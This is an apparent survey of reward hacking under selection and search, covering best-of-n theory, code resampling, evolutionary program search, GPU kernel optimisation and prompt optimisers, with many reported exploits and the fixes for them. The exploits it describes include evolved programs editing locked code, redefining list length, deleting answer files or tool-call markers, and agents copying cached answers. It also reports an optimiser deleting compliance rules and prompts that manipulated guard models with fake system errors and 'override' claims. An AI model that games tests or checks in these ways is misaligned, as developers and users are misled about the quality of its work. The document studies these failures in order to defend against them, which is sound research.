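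Experiments with trained reward models differ in how often true reward declines as n grows. Khalaf and colleagues trained small reward models on preferences from a larger one that stood in for human judgement, then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, the true reward rose and then fell. Gui and colleagues examined 65 pairings of tasks and reward models and found few declines, all in code generation. They used only 32 responses per prompt, so their results don't cover larger n.

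In a separate test, Gui and colleagues used four reward models to score 256 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems. When the models were given both question and answer, none showed a statistically supported decline in the correctness of the selected answers as n increased. When one model was given only the answer, correctness peaked at n = 4 and was six percentage points lower at n = 256. Correctness did not drop significantly when the question was masked instead of deleted, so the unfamiliar input format may have caused the decline.

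Gui and colleagues also found no supported decline on GSM8K, the set of school maths problems, but *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports a clear rise and fall on the same set. So whether larger samples do harm doesn't depend on the task alone.

One remedy is to follow the score less strictly. Soft best-of-n picks each candidate with probability proportional to exp(λ · score), so λ = 0 gives a random choice and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. Khalaf and colleagues tested it with scores that were wrong only for the top 5% of responses. With about 50 or more samples, soft selection with a well-chosen λ achieved around 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. Their method for tuning λ needs outputs with known true rewards, so it cannot correct errors that also appear in those reference rewards.

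### Distance from the original model

Best-of-n can move the output distribution only a limited distance from the original model. If no two outputs tie, the winner's rank has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, while an unselected output's rank has density 1. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over winners:

KL = ∫ n uⁿ⁻¹ · log(n uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The second term appears because log u averages −1/n over winners. The formula gives 1.40 at n = 10, 3.62 at n = 100 and 5.91 at n = 1,000.

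Many papers treated this expression as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that it is an upper bound:

KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n.

For a model with two equally likely outputs, the divergence is only log 2, about 0.69, even if selection always returns the better one, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when every output has a probability far below 1/n².

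Limiting KL divergence from the base model does not exclude rare exploits. Best-of-1,000 sampling has a KL divergence of at most 5.91 nats, yet if the highest-scoring response is an exploit with a 1-in-1,000 chance of appearing in each sample, the method returns it 63% of the time.

Gao and colleagues used KL to compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning in 2022. A reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, and optimised GPT-3 models against the smaller ones. The reinforcement learning used PPO, an older policy-gradient method. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted the large model's score with two curves:

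best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Each method has its own α, which governs the early gain, and β, which governs the later loss. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results up to n = 1,000 and confirmed its predictions up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β under both methods, so optimising against them did less damage.

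Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to raise the true score and to lower it. The KL of best-of-n grows roughly with log n, while that of reinforcement learning grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. When Gao and colleagues plotted the true score against the small reward model's score, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak. They concluded that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation between methods, because weights can drift in directions that affect neither score. Their experiment could not detect errors in the large reward model, because they used its scores as the true scores.

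Wahi uses a small counterexample to show that moving a model farther from its starting distribution need not increase exploitation. The model produces three worthless outputs with equal probability, and the evaluator scores the second 1 and the others 0. Changing the probabilities to 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15 gives a KL divergence of 0.280 and lowers the average score from 0.33 to 0.15. Changing them instead to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27 gives a divergence of only 0.013 but raises the score to 0.40. Exploitation therefore depends on the direction of a change as well as its size. The example does not show that optimisers become safer as they move farther, because an optimiser seeking a high score would never choose the first change.

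Wahi notes that if the evaluator's errors span a range of width M, the average overestimate can grow by at most M·√(KL/2), where KL measures how far selection shifts the outputs from the original distribution. For best-of-n, the KL bound passes 2 at n = 20. From there the limit exceeds M and is uninformative, because the average overestimate can't grow by more than M anyway.

### Resampling code until it passes the tests

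Unit tests usually return only pass or fail, so best-of-n becomes resampling, in which the model writes programs until one passes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied this in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, using HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. They selected programs with HumanEval's original tests and measured correctness with a much larger set of tests.

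More attempts make it likelier that some program passes, but they don't make a passing program likelier to be correct. If a share r of the model's programs is correct, and the tests accept all correct programs and reject a share s of wrong ones, then the correct share of accepted programs is

r / ( r + (1 − r)(1 − s) ).

This formula does not depend on the number of attempts. For Llama 3.1 8B, Stroebl and colleagues estimated that 58% of tasks were easy, with a probability r = 0.87 that a single attempt is correct, and 42% were hard, with r = 0.13. The tests rejected 75% of wrong programs. Accepted programs are then correct 96% of the time on easy tasks and 37% of the time on hard ones. Even with unlimited attempts, overall accuracy would rise only from 56% to 72%.

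Later attempts are also riskier, because the easy tasks soon drop out. Hard tasks make up 42% of first attempts, 83% of second attempts and 97% of third attempts. Suppose a correct program is worth 1, a wrong program that passes is worth −1, and giving up is worth 0. The second attempt then adds 0.023 per task on average, but the third subtracts 0.011, so the best limit is two attempts. If a wrong program that passes is worth −2, the best limit is one.

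In experiments with real samples, Stroebl and colleagues found that when the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models. At high enough penalties, making no attempts was best. Without a penalty, extra attempts can only help, so a finite limit is best only when submitting a wrong program is worse than giving up. The limit also varied by model. The share of wrong programs among those accepted rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B, but slowly for Code Llama.

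Weaker models produced more wrong programs that passed the tests, and some could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited resampling. The wrong programs that Stroebl and colleagues read contained ordinary bugs. One was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also cut off their decimals, which the original tests missed because they used only whole numbers. Nothing suggests that the model was tailoring its programs to the tests. Selection can exploit an evaluator's mistakes even when the model that writes the programs has no tendency to do so.

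Better tests raise the limit on what best-of-n selection can achieve. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a way to improve the tests in SWE-Gym, a collection of software tasks for training agents. The researchers collected patches that passed the existing tests, had two families of language models look for faulty ones, and turned each confirmed counterexample into a new test. This produced 493 tests for 143 tasks. Two of the researchers checked 15 of the patches labelled faulty. One judged 10 to be incorrect and the other judged 12 to be incorrect, so some of the labels were wrong.

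### Selection at every step of an agent's run

An agent can also select among candidates at every step, which gives the evaluator's errors more chances to affect the result. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this on a simulated robot in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*. The robot's model, π0.5, turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Every five control steps, the model proposed up to 75 short movements, a simulator predicted the result of each, and the robot carried out the one with the best combined score for progress and safety. An episode of 200 steps could therefore involve 40 selections.

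Khattar and colleagues planted errors in the predictions while leaving the robot's actual environment unchanged. They either added random noise to the predicted positions of objects or made the predicted arm respond too strongly or too weakly. Across 60 tasks, the results were as follows:

| Predictions | Candidates | Safe completion | Episodes with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None needed | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
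| Accurate | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| With planted errors | 75 | 47.0% | 9.1% |

On average, selection still helped slightly despite the errors, but it lost most of its safety benefit. On some tasks, adding candidates made the results worse. In one group of tasks near a simulated human, where the arm was predicted to be more responsive than it was, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75. Each figure comes from only 50 episodes, so chance could explain the drop, and Khattar and colleagues chose to report this group because it showed the effect.

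A second analysis better isolates the effect of breadth. Khattar and colleagues saved decisions for which the model had proposed 75 movements, then repeated the selection using only the first n of them. They excluded every movement that the noisy simulator predicted to be unsafe. Unsafe selections still rose from 95 at n = 5 to 161 at n = 75, because a larger pool contained more movements that scored well and wrongly appeared safe. Part of the increase may have occurred because the analysis skipped any decision with no apparently safe candidate, which happened less often with larger pools.

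With 75 candidates, soft selection raised the safe completion rate from 48.7% to 53.0% when the predicted arm responded too weakly, and from 47.8% to 52.2% when it responded too strongly. It helped much less when positions were noisy. Both improved rates are higher than the 49.8% that strict selection achieved with accurate predictions. The difference is small enough to be chance, but the score based on accurate predictions may also have been a flawed proxy, since it covered only the next five control steps.

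### Training on the selected outputs

Some developers also train the model on the outputs selected this way, as Beirami and colleagues say Meta did with Llama 2. In expert iteration, the model produces outputs, the evaluator selects some, and the model learns to imitate them before the next round. The model can then become more likely to produce an exploit with each round.

If the model learns to reproduce the winners exactly, one round of best-of-n changes the probability of scoring at or below a given level from F to Fⁿ, and k rounds change it to F raised to the power nᵏ. Three rounds of best-of-10 therefore have the same effect as a single best-of-1,000. An exploit that starts in 0.1% of outputs and outscores everything else would reach 1% after one round, 9.5% after two, 63% after three and over 99.9% after four. Real training copies the winners imperfectly, so actual rates could be higher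 or lower. The calculation also assumes graded scores. With a pass-or-fail evaluator, a model that copied the winners exactly would pass every time after the first round, and further rounds on the same task would change nothing.

What the model learns depends on which answers the evaluator selects. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) studies expert iteration on tasks that a model can game. In one task, a second model rates how far an answer agrees with the user's stated views, and answers that score above 0.9 out of 1 count as high-reward. Training on those answers teaches the model to tell users what they want to hear.

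Hard prompts are a particular problem for this kind of training, because sampling many answers can turn up one that passes even when few or none are correct. Suppose an evaluator accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. If half of all attempts at a prompt pass, about 1% of the passing answers are wrong. If one attempt in eight passes, about 7% are wrong, and if one in 64 passes, about 64% are. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in mathematical reasoning. Human experts rechecked passing answers and found more errors among prompts that had needed more samples. Language-model judges underestimated the number of errors.

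## Evolutionary search over programs, and GPU kernels as a comparison

Program evolution also builds on its highest-scoring programs, but it keeps them as code instead of training a model to imitate them. The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, and OpenEvolve is an open-source counterpart. Researchers use both to search for mathematical constructions and faster algorithms. People found many of the known exploits by reading the code behind suspiciously good scores.

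### The search loop

Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, set out OpenEvolve's loop in detail. Each iteration goes as follows:

1. The software picks a parent from an archive of scored programs, favouring those that are recent and have high scores.
2. It writes a prompt containing the parent's code and three to five other programs from the archive.
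3. The language model replies with an edit to the parent.
4. The software applies the edit and checks that the new program is valid code.
5. The evaluator runs the program on a small test, and on a larger one if the first score is high enough.
6. The program enters the archive if its slot is empty or if it scores strictly higher than the program already there.

OpenEvolve sorts programs into the slots by length and by how much their code differs from that of other programs. It keeps several separate archives, called islands, and periodically copies some programs between them.

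This loop is well suited to finding bugs in evaluators. An evolved program often runs in the same process as the evaluator and passes the evaluator objects it has built. A mistake anywhere in the surrounding software can therefore become an exploit, even if the scoring formula is sound. When an exploit outscores a legitimate program in the same slot, it replaces that program. The software then shows the exploit to the language model as an example of good work, and later edits inherit it unless they remove it. Sorting programs by their code does little to prevent this, since many versions of one exploit can differ in length and wording.

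The loop can also assemble an exploit in stages. Suppose an exploit needs two edits, each with a 1 in 100 chance of appearing in any attempt. If every attempt started from scratch, both edits would appear together once in 10,000 attempts on average. If the first edit raises the score by itself, evolution keeps it, so the search needs about 100 attempts for each edit, or 200 in all. This advantage mostly disappears if the first edit doesn't raise the score.

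Evolutionary methods found such bugs long before language models could write the edits. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who had evolved programs, robots and simulated creatures. Two concern GenProg, which repairs software by evolving its source code. In one test, GenProg had to fix a sorting program, and the evaluator checked only that the output was in order. The evolved program returned an empty list, which always passes that check. In the other, the evaluator compared the output with a file of correct answers. The evolved program deleted the file, so producing no output counted as a match. Checking that every input item was still in the output would have prevented the first hack, and blocking the program's access to the answer file would have prevented the second.

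Lehman and colleagues chose their anecdotes from 90 submissions and note that researchers usually fix such bugs without publishing them. The collection therefore shows that exploits occur in many kinds of evolutionary search, but not how often.

### An unchecked output length

A language model's KV cache stores intermediate results for every token of the prompt. For long prompts it can take up as much memory as the model's weights, so developers look for ways to discard the entries that matter least. Poudel and colleagues evolved programs that decide which entries to keep. They scored each program by how well Llama-3.1-8B did with the remaining entries on RULER, a set of tests with long prompts.

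Two of four runs ended with programs that supposedly discarded 88% of the cache but scored 95.6, compared with 95.7 for the model with its full cache. A token-by-token inspection showed that both programs kept every entry.

The original code ordered the token positions so that the k most useful came last, then returned only those k. The language model deleted the step that cut the list to k, so the program returned every position. The evaluator never compared the length of the list with the number of entries the program was allowed to keep.

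Poudel and colleagues added that check, along with checks that the positions are valid and contain no repeats. A program that fails is now marked invalid and kept out of the archive, whatever its score. They also restored the missing instruction in the two programs and tested them again. The scores fell to 68.2 and 27.0, so neither run had improved on existing methods such as the hand-designed ChunkKV, which scored 69.2.

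The exploit was also a much smaller edit than the honest improvement, since deleting a few characters was enough to reach the maximum score. The best policy in the study scored 84.6 and relied on three measures of how much attention each token receives from the model. The evolving programs had access to all three but used none of them in 2,000 iterations across these four runs.

### An edit to locked code

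In a longer run of 1,500 iterations, a program using the same exploit displaced a good one. At iteration 1,073, the best program used all three attention measures and scored 90.7 with 83% of the cache discarded, close to the 91.2 of the study's best policy. At iteration 1,264, a program that scored 95.6 replaced it. The new program had again dropped the instruction that shortens the list, even though this time the researchers had marked that part of the file as outside the editable region.

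They had assumed that OpenEvolve would enforce those markers, but its standard prompt did not mention them. The code that applied the edits also did not check each edit's location or reject changes outside the region the model was allowed to change.

Poudel and colleagues propose a fix of about ten lines that would reject such edits, and a sentence in the prompt saying so. They discarded the result from iteration 1,264 and reported the earlier program, but did not repeat the run with the fix. Checking the length of the output would also have caught this exploit. Locking the code would not have stopped the exploit in the shorter runs, where the instruction was in code the model could edit. Checking what a program returns is therefore the more general defence here.

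### Redefined lengths and partial credit in AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve does not let programs change the evaluation function, but a program can still control what that function receives. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. One reported that the system had created a new type of list and "updated the meaning of length".

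This works because the programs are written in Python, which lets an object's own code set the length that an evaluator measures. A program can therefore return an object that holds three items but reports a length of 1,000. Anthropic's models similarly submitted an object that counted as equal to anything in the coding environments described earlier. Converting the output to an ordinary list before measuring it would prevent this. Bäuerle and colleagues do not say how the mathematician dealt with the problem.

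They did add a general safeguard, a language model that checks each experiment's set-up and flags known types of exploit before the search begins. It caught common problems, but new exploits still appeared regularly during searches. Participants typically ran a short experiment, checked it for exploits, tightened the evaluator and started again. The study draws on interviews and logs and does not give an exploit rate.

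Tightening the evaluator can make the search harder. One participant was looking for a small set of planes that together cut every edge of a shape. A score that rewarded only complete solutions didn't show whether the search was getting closer, so the participant asked for partial credit. But in this problem, a set of planes that cuts 99% of the edges may be nothing like one that cuts them all. The AlphaEvolve team suggested a large penalty for each missed edge, which would give the search some direction while still ranking complete solutions first.

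### Cheap language models inside the evaluator

In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and found what they call a "cheating phenomenon". One source was approximation. For example, a problem may require a function to be positive everywhere, but a program can test it at only a limited number of points, so a function that dips below zero between them can still pass.

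For a problem about the largest object that fits through a bending corridor, they avoided this kind of error by counting only the parts of the object that were certain to stay inside. The evaluator gave a volume of at least 1.81, slightly below their estimate of 1.84 for the true figure, but a program could not gain from gaps in the approximation.

Other exploits involved language models in the evaluator. In a guessing game, the evolved program had to identify a hidden mathematical function. It could pay either to evaluate the function at a point or to ask a simple question of a language model that knew the function but was instructed never to reveal it. Scoring one program meant playing the game with about a hundred functions, which required hundreds of calls, so the researchers used a very cheap model.

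At first, the evolved programs asked sensible questions, such as whether the function was periodic. But the game didn't limit what the model could reply, and later programs phrased a question in a way that sometimes made the model state the function. The best programs were then those that extracted the answer fastest.

The researchers then restricted the replies to yes or no and treated anything else as a yes. This stopped the leak. The evolved programs did better than programs that could not consult a language model, but they were less reliable than the researchers had hoped because the cheap model often got difficult questions wrong.

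In one logic puzzle, an exploit developed in stages. Three doors hide prizes of $0, $100 and $110, and a program may ask three guards a total of two yes-or-no questions before opening a door. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and the third tells the truth only about Door A. Opening a door at random would earn $70 on average. AlphaEvolve soon found questions that logically guarantee $110, but they earned only $83 because the convoluted wording confused the cheap language models playing the guards.

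Clearer wording raised the average to $94. The model that wrote the edits then wrote that it could attack the simulation instead of solving the puzzle, and it began writing questions that manipulated the guards. Asking a guard to answer as if it were the truthful one earned $98. A question that began with a false report of a system error earned $103. Finally, telling the guards that an override had suspended their personalities earned the full $110.

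Each version scored slightly higher than the one before, so the search could keep it and build on it. The puzzle also differs from the other cases because the evaluator had given a perfect solution too low a score. Clearer wording recovered $11 of the missing $27, and the manipulation recovered the other $16. A check that the guards kept to their roles would have blocked the manipulation, but only more reliable guards would have given the honest solution its proper score. Georgiev and colleagues do not report a fix.

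### Crashed servers and lucky scores in the Gemini study

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to evolve designs for probes, which are small classifiers that detect harmful requests from a language model's internal activity. They also used it to evolve a prompt for generating jailbreaks, which are requests written to get past a model's safeguards.

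The exploit occurred in the jailbreak task, where some early runs produced jailbreaks so long that they crashed the servers running the target model. The evaluator counted missing responses as successes. The researchers changed the score to count them as failures, which they say mitigated the problem.

The search for probe designs had trouble with noise instead. A probe's accuracy depends partly on its random starting values, and AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs, so the top scores included some luck, as with best-of-n selection. Kramár and colleagues believe this effect caused a large early improvement in the scores. They reduced the effect by training each design several times from different random starts.

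Noise can give a program in an evolving archive a lucky score that keeps it in its slot, but its descendants are scored afresh and don't inherit the luck. They do inherit any exploit, because it is part of the code. Some of the improvement was real despite the noise. On separate test data, the final evolved probe had a weighted error of 2.53%, compared with 3.53% for the standard design the search started from.

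### Markers removed by the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves the code of a coding agent, including the code the agent uses to modify itself. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes an attempt to stop the agent from claiming to have used a tool when it had not. The software inserted markers into the log whenever the agent used a tool. If the same markers appeared in the language model's own text, the evaluator counted this as an imitated tool call.

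One evolved agent scored highly without solving the problem. Its code replaced the text markers that the evaluator relied on with a different log format. The agent's own code produced those markers, and the evaluator did not check that they were still there. A separate record of tool calls, kept where the agent could not edit it, would have prevented this.

Another agent scored 1.67 without the exploit. Its lineage first improved the record of tool calls, then deleted claims of tool use from the output when no call had taken place. The researchers also found exploits more often when the agents could see the checking functions. Hiding these functions therefore helped, but the agent still controlled the markers.

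### Evolution and reinforcement learning against a kernel timer

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor, for example to multiply two matrices. An evaluator runs the new kernel and a trusted reference version on the same inputs, compares the outputs and times both. Developers have used evolution and reinforcement learning to optimise kernels against such evaluators, and both methods produced kernels that exploited them.

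In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which uses language models to evolve kernels. Sakana advertised speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over standard PyTorch code. Outside programmers soon tested the published kernels and found that one with a very large advertised speed-up was slower than the code it was meant to replace.

Sakana then acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code. A kernel could skip the computation and return a block of memory that still held the reference version's answer, which the evaluator accepted as correct. The evaluator should have kept the reference answer out of memory that the kernel could reuse. Sakana strengthened its tests and withdrew the affected claims. Its researchers later published robust-kbench, a benchmark that tests kernels under more varied conditions.

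CUDA-L1 (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to generate GPU kernels, and the model learned to exploit the timer. A GPU can run several queues of work, called streams, at the same time, but the timer measured only the main one. The model moved work to other streams, so the timer stopped before the work had finished. CUDA-L1 reports this exploit in 82 of 250 generated kernels (32.8%), with a false overall speed-up of 18 times. The corrected evaluator waits for every stream to finish before it stops the timer. A revised version of the paper reports an average speed-up of 3.12 times and a median of 1.42.

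Kevin (2025), a 32-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, was rewarded for writing GPU kernels that were both correct and fast. In early experiments, models copied the PyTorch reference instead of writing a kernel. Some wrapped a broken kernel in code that fell back on the reference whenever the kernel failed. The evaluator compared outputs but did not check which code had produced them. Kevin's developers then gave zero reward to any answer that used the reference functions or contained no kernel of its own.

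Each exploit used a gap in that project's evaluator. Sakana's evaluator left the answer in memory, CUDA-L1's timer measured only one CUDA stream, and Kevin's evaluator accepted kernels that reused existing code. Both weight updates and program evolution can therefore exploit a kernel evaluator. These projects don't establish which does so more readily, because they used different evaluators, models and search budgets, and only CUDA-L1 reports the share of kernels affected.

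### Evolution compared with independent sampling

Evolution may contribute little to finding an exploit, because a search that tries thousands of programs would find some exploits even if it wrote each program from scratch. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) provides data that help separate the effect of evolution from the effect of trying many programs. The study used GPT-5 mini with three evolutionary methods (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve) on five tasks. Each method had 40 separate runs of 200 iterations on each task, which gives 8,000 programs for each combination of method and task.

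One task was to schedule database transactions so that they finished as soon as possible. The score was 1,000,000 / (1 + T), where T is the total time taken. The evaluator checked that a schedule did not repeat a transaction, but not that it included every transaction. In two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs, the best program scheduled one transaction from each set of 100 and skipped the rest. This cut T to 46 and raised the score to 21,277. The best complete schedule, from EvoX, had a T of 227 and a score of 4,386.

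A small study would probably have missed this. The exploit appeared in two of 40 runs, so a researcher who made only one run would have had a 5% chance of seeing it. The chance rises to 15% with three runs and 44% with ten.

The exploit also distorted the comparison between methods. AdaEvolve had the highest average score per run, at 4,766, ahead of EvoX at 4,255 and OpenEvolve at 4,229. If both exploits scored about 21,277, AdaEvolve's other 38 runs averaged about 3,900, the lowest average of the three methods.

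In a follow-up, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) audited the best program from each run. The table shows what each task's evaluator accepted.

| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | Schedules with transactions missing | 3 of 120 |
| Cloudcast (sending data between servers) | Plans that sent no data | 2 of 113 |
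| Cloudcast | Plans that misstated their own cost | 2 of 113 |
| PRISM (managing language-model servers) | Servers that answered 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
| Circle packing | No invalid programs | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn triangle problem | No invalid programs | 0 of 120 |

The last two tasks are geometric, and their evaluators check the whole output. The same model and the same three methods produced no exploits on these tasks, which suggests that the evaluators explain much of the difference. But the tasks also differ in other ways, and nobody removed the checks from the geometric tasks to see whether exploits would appear.

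In the worst scheduling run in the audit, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates reached the score it produced.

To measure what evolution adds, Oved and colleagues compared each method with 8,000 programs that the model had written independently from the task description. Earlier comparisons gave both sides the same number of programs, which favours evolution because its prompts include earlier programs and so use more tokens. An evolved program took 16,000 to 39,000 tokens and an independent one took 4,000 to 6,000, so independent sampling allows about six times as many attempts for the same number of tokens.

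Before the audit, AdaEvolve's best scheduling score was 5.06 times that of independent sampling at equal token cost. When the researchers excluded incomplete schedules, the ratio fell to 1.02, so nearly all of evolution's apparent benefit on this task had come from the exploit. Across all 15 pairings of task and method, evolution led by at most 5% in 12, and in one of those sampling was slightly ahead. The other three were all on the Heilbronn problem, where evolution scored 23 to 28% higher. These margins may understate evolution's advantage, because its scores were still rising when the comparison ended.

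Evolution may have helped to find the scheduling exploit, though it did little to improve honest schedules. The lead of 5.06 implies that the best independent program scored only about 4,200, so none of the independent programs seems to have used the extreme version of the exploit. But EvoX did not find the extreme version in its 40 runs either. Only three of the 120 runs were affected, so chance could easily explain why the exploit appeared under one approach and not another.

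The results also depend on which model writes the edits. When Oved and colleagues repeated the scheduling task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, all 118 winning programs they examined scheduled every transaction, but on Cloudcast, three winners still misstated their cost. Evolution's honest advantage over sampling was also larger with this model, at 15 to 25% on scheduling and 53 to 59% on Cloudcast.

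## Prompt optimisers that rewrite an agent's instructions

A prompt optimiser runs much the same loop as program evolution, but it edits an agent's instructions instead of a program. It depends on the same kinds of faulty evaluators. However, any exploit it writes into the instructions is in plain language, so a developer can read and delete it.

### How GEPA works

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced a prompt optimiser that learns from transcripts as well as scores. It splits the training tasks into two sets, one for proposing edits and one for choosing between prompts. It scores the starting prompt on the second set and then repeats these steps:

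1. The software picks a prompt from a pool of candidates.
2. It runs the agent with that prompt on a small batch of tasks from the first set. It records the agent's reasoning, tool calls, tool outputs and scores, along with any text from the evaluator, such as compiler errors.
3. A language model reads this record and the current prompt, diagnoses what went wrong and writes new instructions.
4. The software runs the agent on the same batch with the new instructions.
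5. If the average score rises, the new prompt joins the pool and the software scores it on the second set. Otherwise the software discards it.

When the budget of rollouts runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average on the second set.

GEPA keeps any prompt that has the top score on at least one task, unless another prompt makes it redundant. It then chooses which of these prompts to edit, favouring those that lead on many tasks. On four tasks, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points when GEPA always edited the prompt with the best average. The rule could also preserve an exploit that works on only one kind of task, because a top score there is enough to keep a prompt in the pool.

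### Large edits compared with small weight updates

GRPO can reinforce an exploit only after the agent has produced it, and it usually needs many small updates to make the exploit common. A prompt optimiser can skip both stages. In the dam example, the evaluator's feedback might be that the answer did not contain the string "53". After a few such messages, a language model could infer how the check works and add an instruction to list every whole number from 1 to 100. No earlier rollout would need to contain such a list, and a single accepted edit could raise the share of answers with lists from one in 1,000 to nearly all.

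Attackers can also manipulate the feedback, and *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised* (2025) reports that prompt optimisers are more vulnerable to this than to poisoned queries.

GEPA needed far fewer rollouts than GRPO when Agrawal and colleagues tested both with Qwen3 8B on six tasks. GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051 rollouts per task, while GRPO used 24,000. The average score rose from 45.2 to 54.9 with GEPA and to 48.9 with GRPO, although GRPO did better on the AIME-2025 mathematics problems (38.0 against 32.0). These figures do not measure reward hacking. Fewer rollouts do not necessarily mean fewer chances to find an exploit, because the model that writes the edits can use information about evaluators from its training.

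Small batches make GEPA's first test of a new prompt noisy. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, split the variance of the reward into two parts, which can be written as

Var(R) = E[Var(R | prompt)] + Var(E[R | prompt]).

The first part comes from random differences between responses to the same prompt, and the second from real differences between prompts. When the first part is much larger, an optimiser has difficulty identifying the better prompt. For example, if an agent passes each task half the time under both the old prompt and the new one, the new prompt will score higher by luck on 34% of three-task batches. GEPA's second set of tasks corrects for much of this luck, but an exploit that the evaluator always rewards will score well on both sets.

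### A deleted rubric

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running prompt optimisers in production, mostly on contracts and legal compliance. One optimiser instead rewrote the prompt of a judge that rated the quality of codebases from 1 to 5. It favoured prompts that lowered the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the judge's rating of each codebase and a reference rating.

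In an early prototype, the model that wrote the edits replaced the judge's scoring rubric with a placeholder. With no rubric, the judge wrote prose that lacked the expected rating fields. The software that read the judge's output ran into errors and silently entered a 3 for every rating. The mean absolute error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the optimiser promoted the empty prompt.

A judge that gives every codebase the same rating can have a lower mean absolute error than one that ranks them correctly. The constant rating that minimises this error is the median of the reference ratings. Suppose four codebases have reference ratings of 2, 3, 3 and 4. A judge that rates them 3, 4, 4 and 5 ranks them perfectly but is always one point too high, so its error is 1. Rating everything 3 gives an error of 0.5 but no information about which codebase is better.

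The placeholder may have started as shorthand, since language models often abbreviate long text instead of repeating it. If so, the exploit arose because selection kept a mistake that scored well, without any attempt to game the score. Treating unreadable output as a failure would have prevented this. Google DeepMind's jailbreak search needed a similar fix.

### Cached answers, borrowed vocabulary and a wrong label

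The agents under evaluation found another exploit by themselves. In early runs, they had file tools and worked in directories that still contained the results of previous evaluations. They listed the files, opened the old results and copied the expected answer. On 47 contract tasks they scored 100%, compared with 68.1% after Wahi deleted the cached results and removed the file tools. On five other suites, agents with access to the answers also scored 100%, while scores without that access ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%.

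Wahi treats the clean score as the agent's true capability, but removing the tools may also have made honest work harder. In one baseline without tools, four cases timed out because the prompt told the agent to read a reference file it could no longer open.

A badly written test case exposed the copying, because the agents that had copied the answers passed it. The reference answer was that a full stop in a standard preamble was a fatal compliance violation, a conclusion no agent would reach by honest analysis.

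In a third incident, the judge that compared the agent's explanations with reference explanations gave too much weight to certain keywords. The optimiser exploited this by instructing the agent to begin every explanation with boilerplate full of those keywords. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in identifying defects did not change.

The size of that jump is uncertain. Wahi's compliance suites, which score explanations, have between 9 and 19 cases each. With so few cases, 23.1% must be 3 out of 13, and 80.0% must be 4 out of 5, 8 out of 10 or 12 out of 15. If both rates come from one of these suites, they cover different numbers of cases.

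The fourth incident began with an error in the software that turned reviewers' comments into labels. The software marked a contract as compliant if it didn't find a particular string, so it labelled a contract compliant even though mandatory tax clauses were missing. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge marked this as a mistake because it contradicted the label. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt, which improved the score but made the agent worse at its job.

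### PROCTOR's acceptance checks

Wahi responded with PROCTOR, a system in which no component can both propose an edit and apply it. An orchestrator holds all the tools and runs the evaluations. One language model diagnoses failures, another drafts an edit, and a third, called the Teacher, reviews the draft.

Before the Teacher sees an edit, the orchestrator applies four deterministic checks, which follow fixed rules instead of a model's judgement. It rejects an edit that

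- adds more than one example,
- changes more than two instructions, or more than five during a planned restructuring,
- tells the agent to read files, browse, run commands or call outside services, or
- makes the prompt unreadable to the software or changes its task or output format.

The Teacher cannot overrule a rejection. If an edit passes both stages, the orchestrator applies it and reruns the training tasks, then undoes the edit if the pass rate falls. Suites with at least 20 cases also have a test set withheld from the three language models. Wahi deliberately includes impossible cases like the one with the full stop, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

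Wahi logged 13 rejections and reversals in about 50 iterations:

| Reason | Count |
|---|---|
| Pass rate fell after the edit | 6 |
| Edit told the agent to use tools | 3 |
| Too many examples | 2 |
| Placeholder replaced the rubric | 1 |
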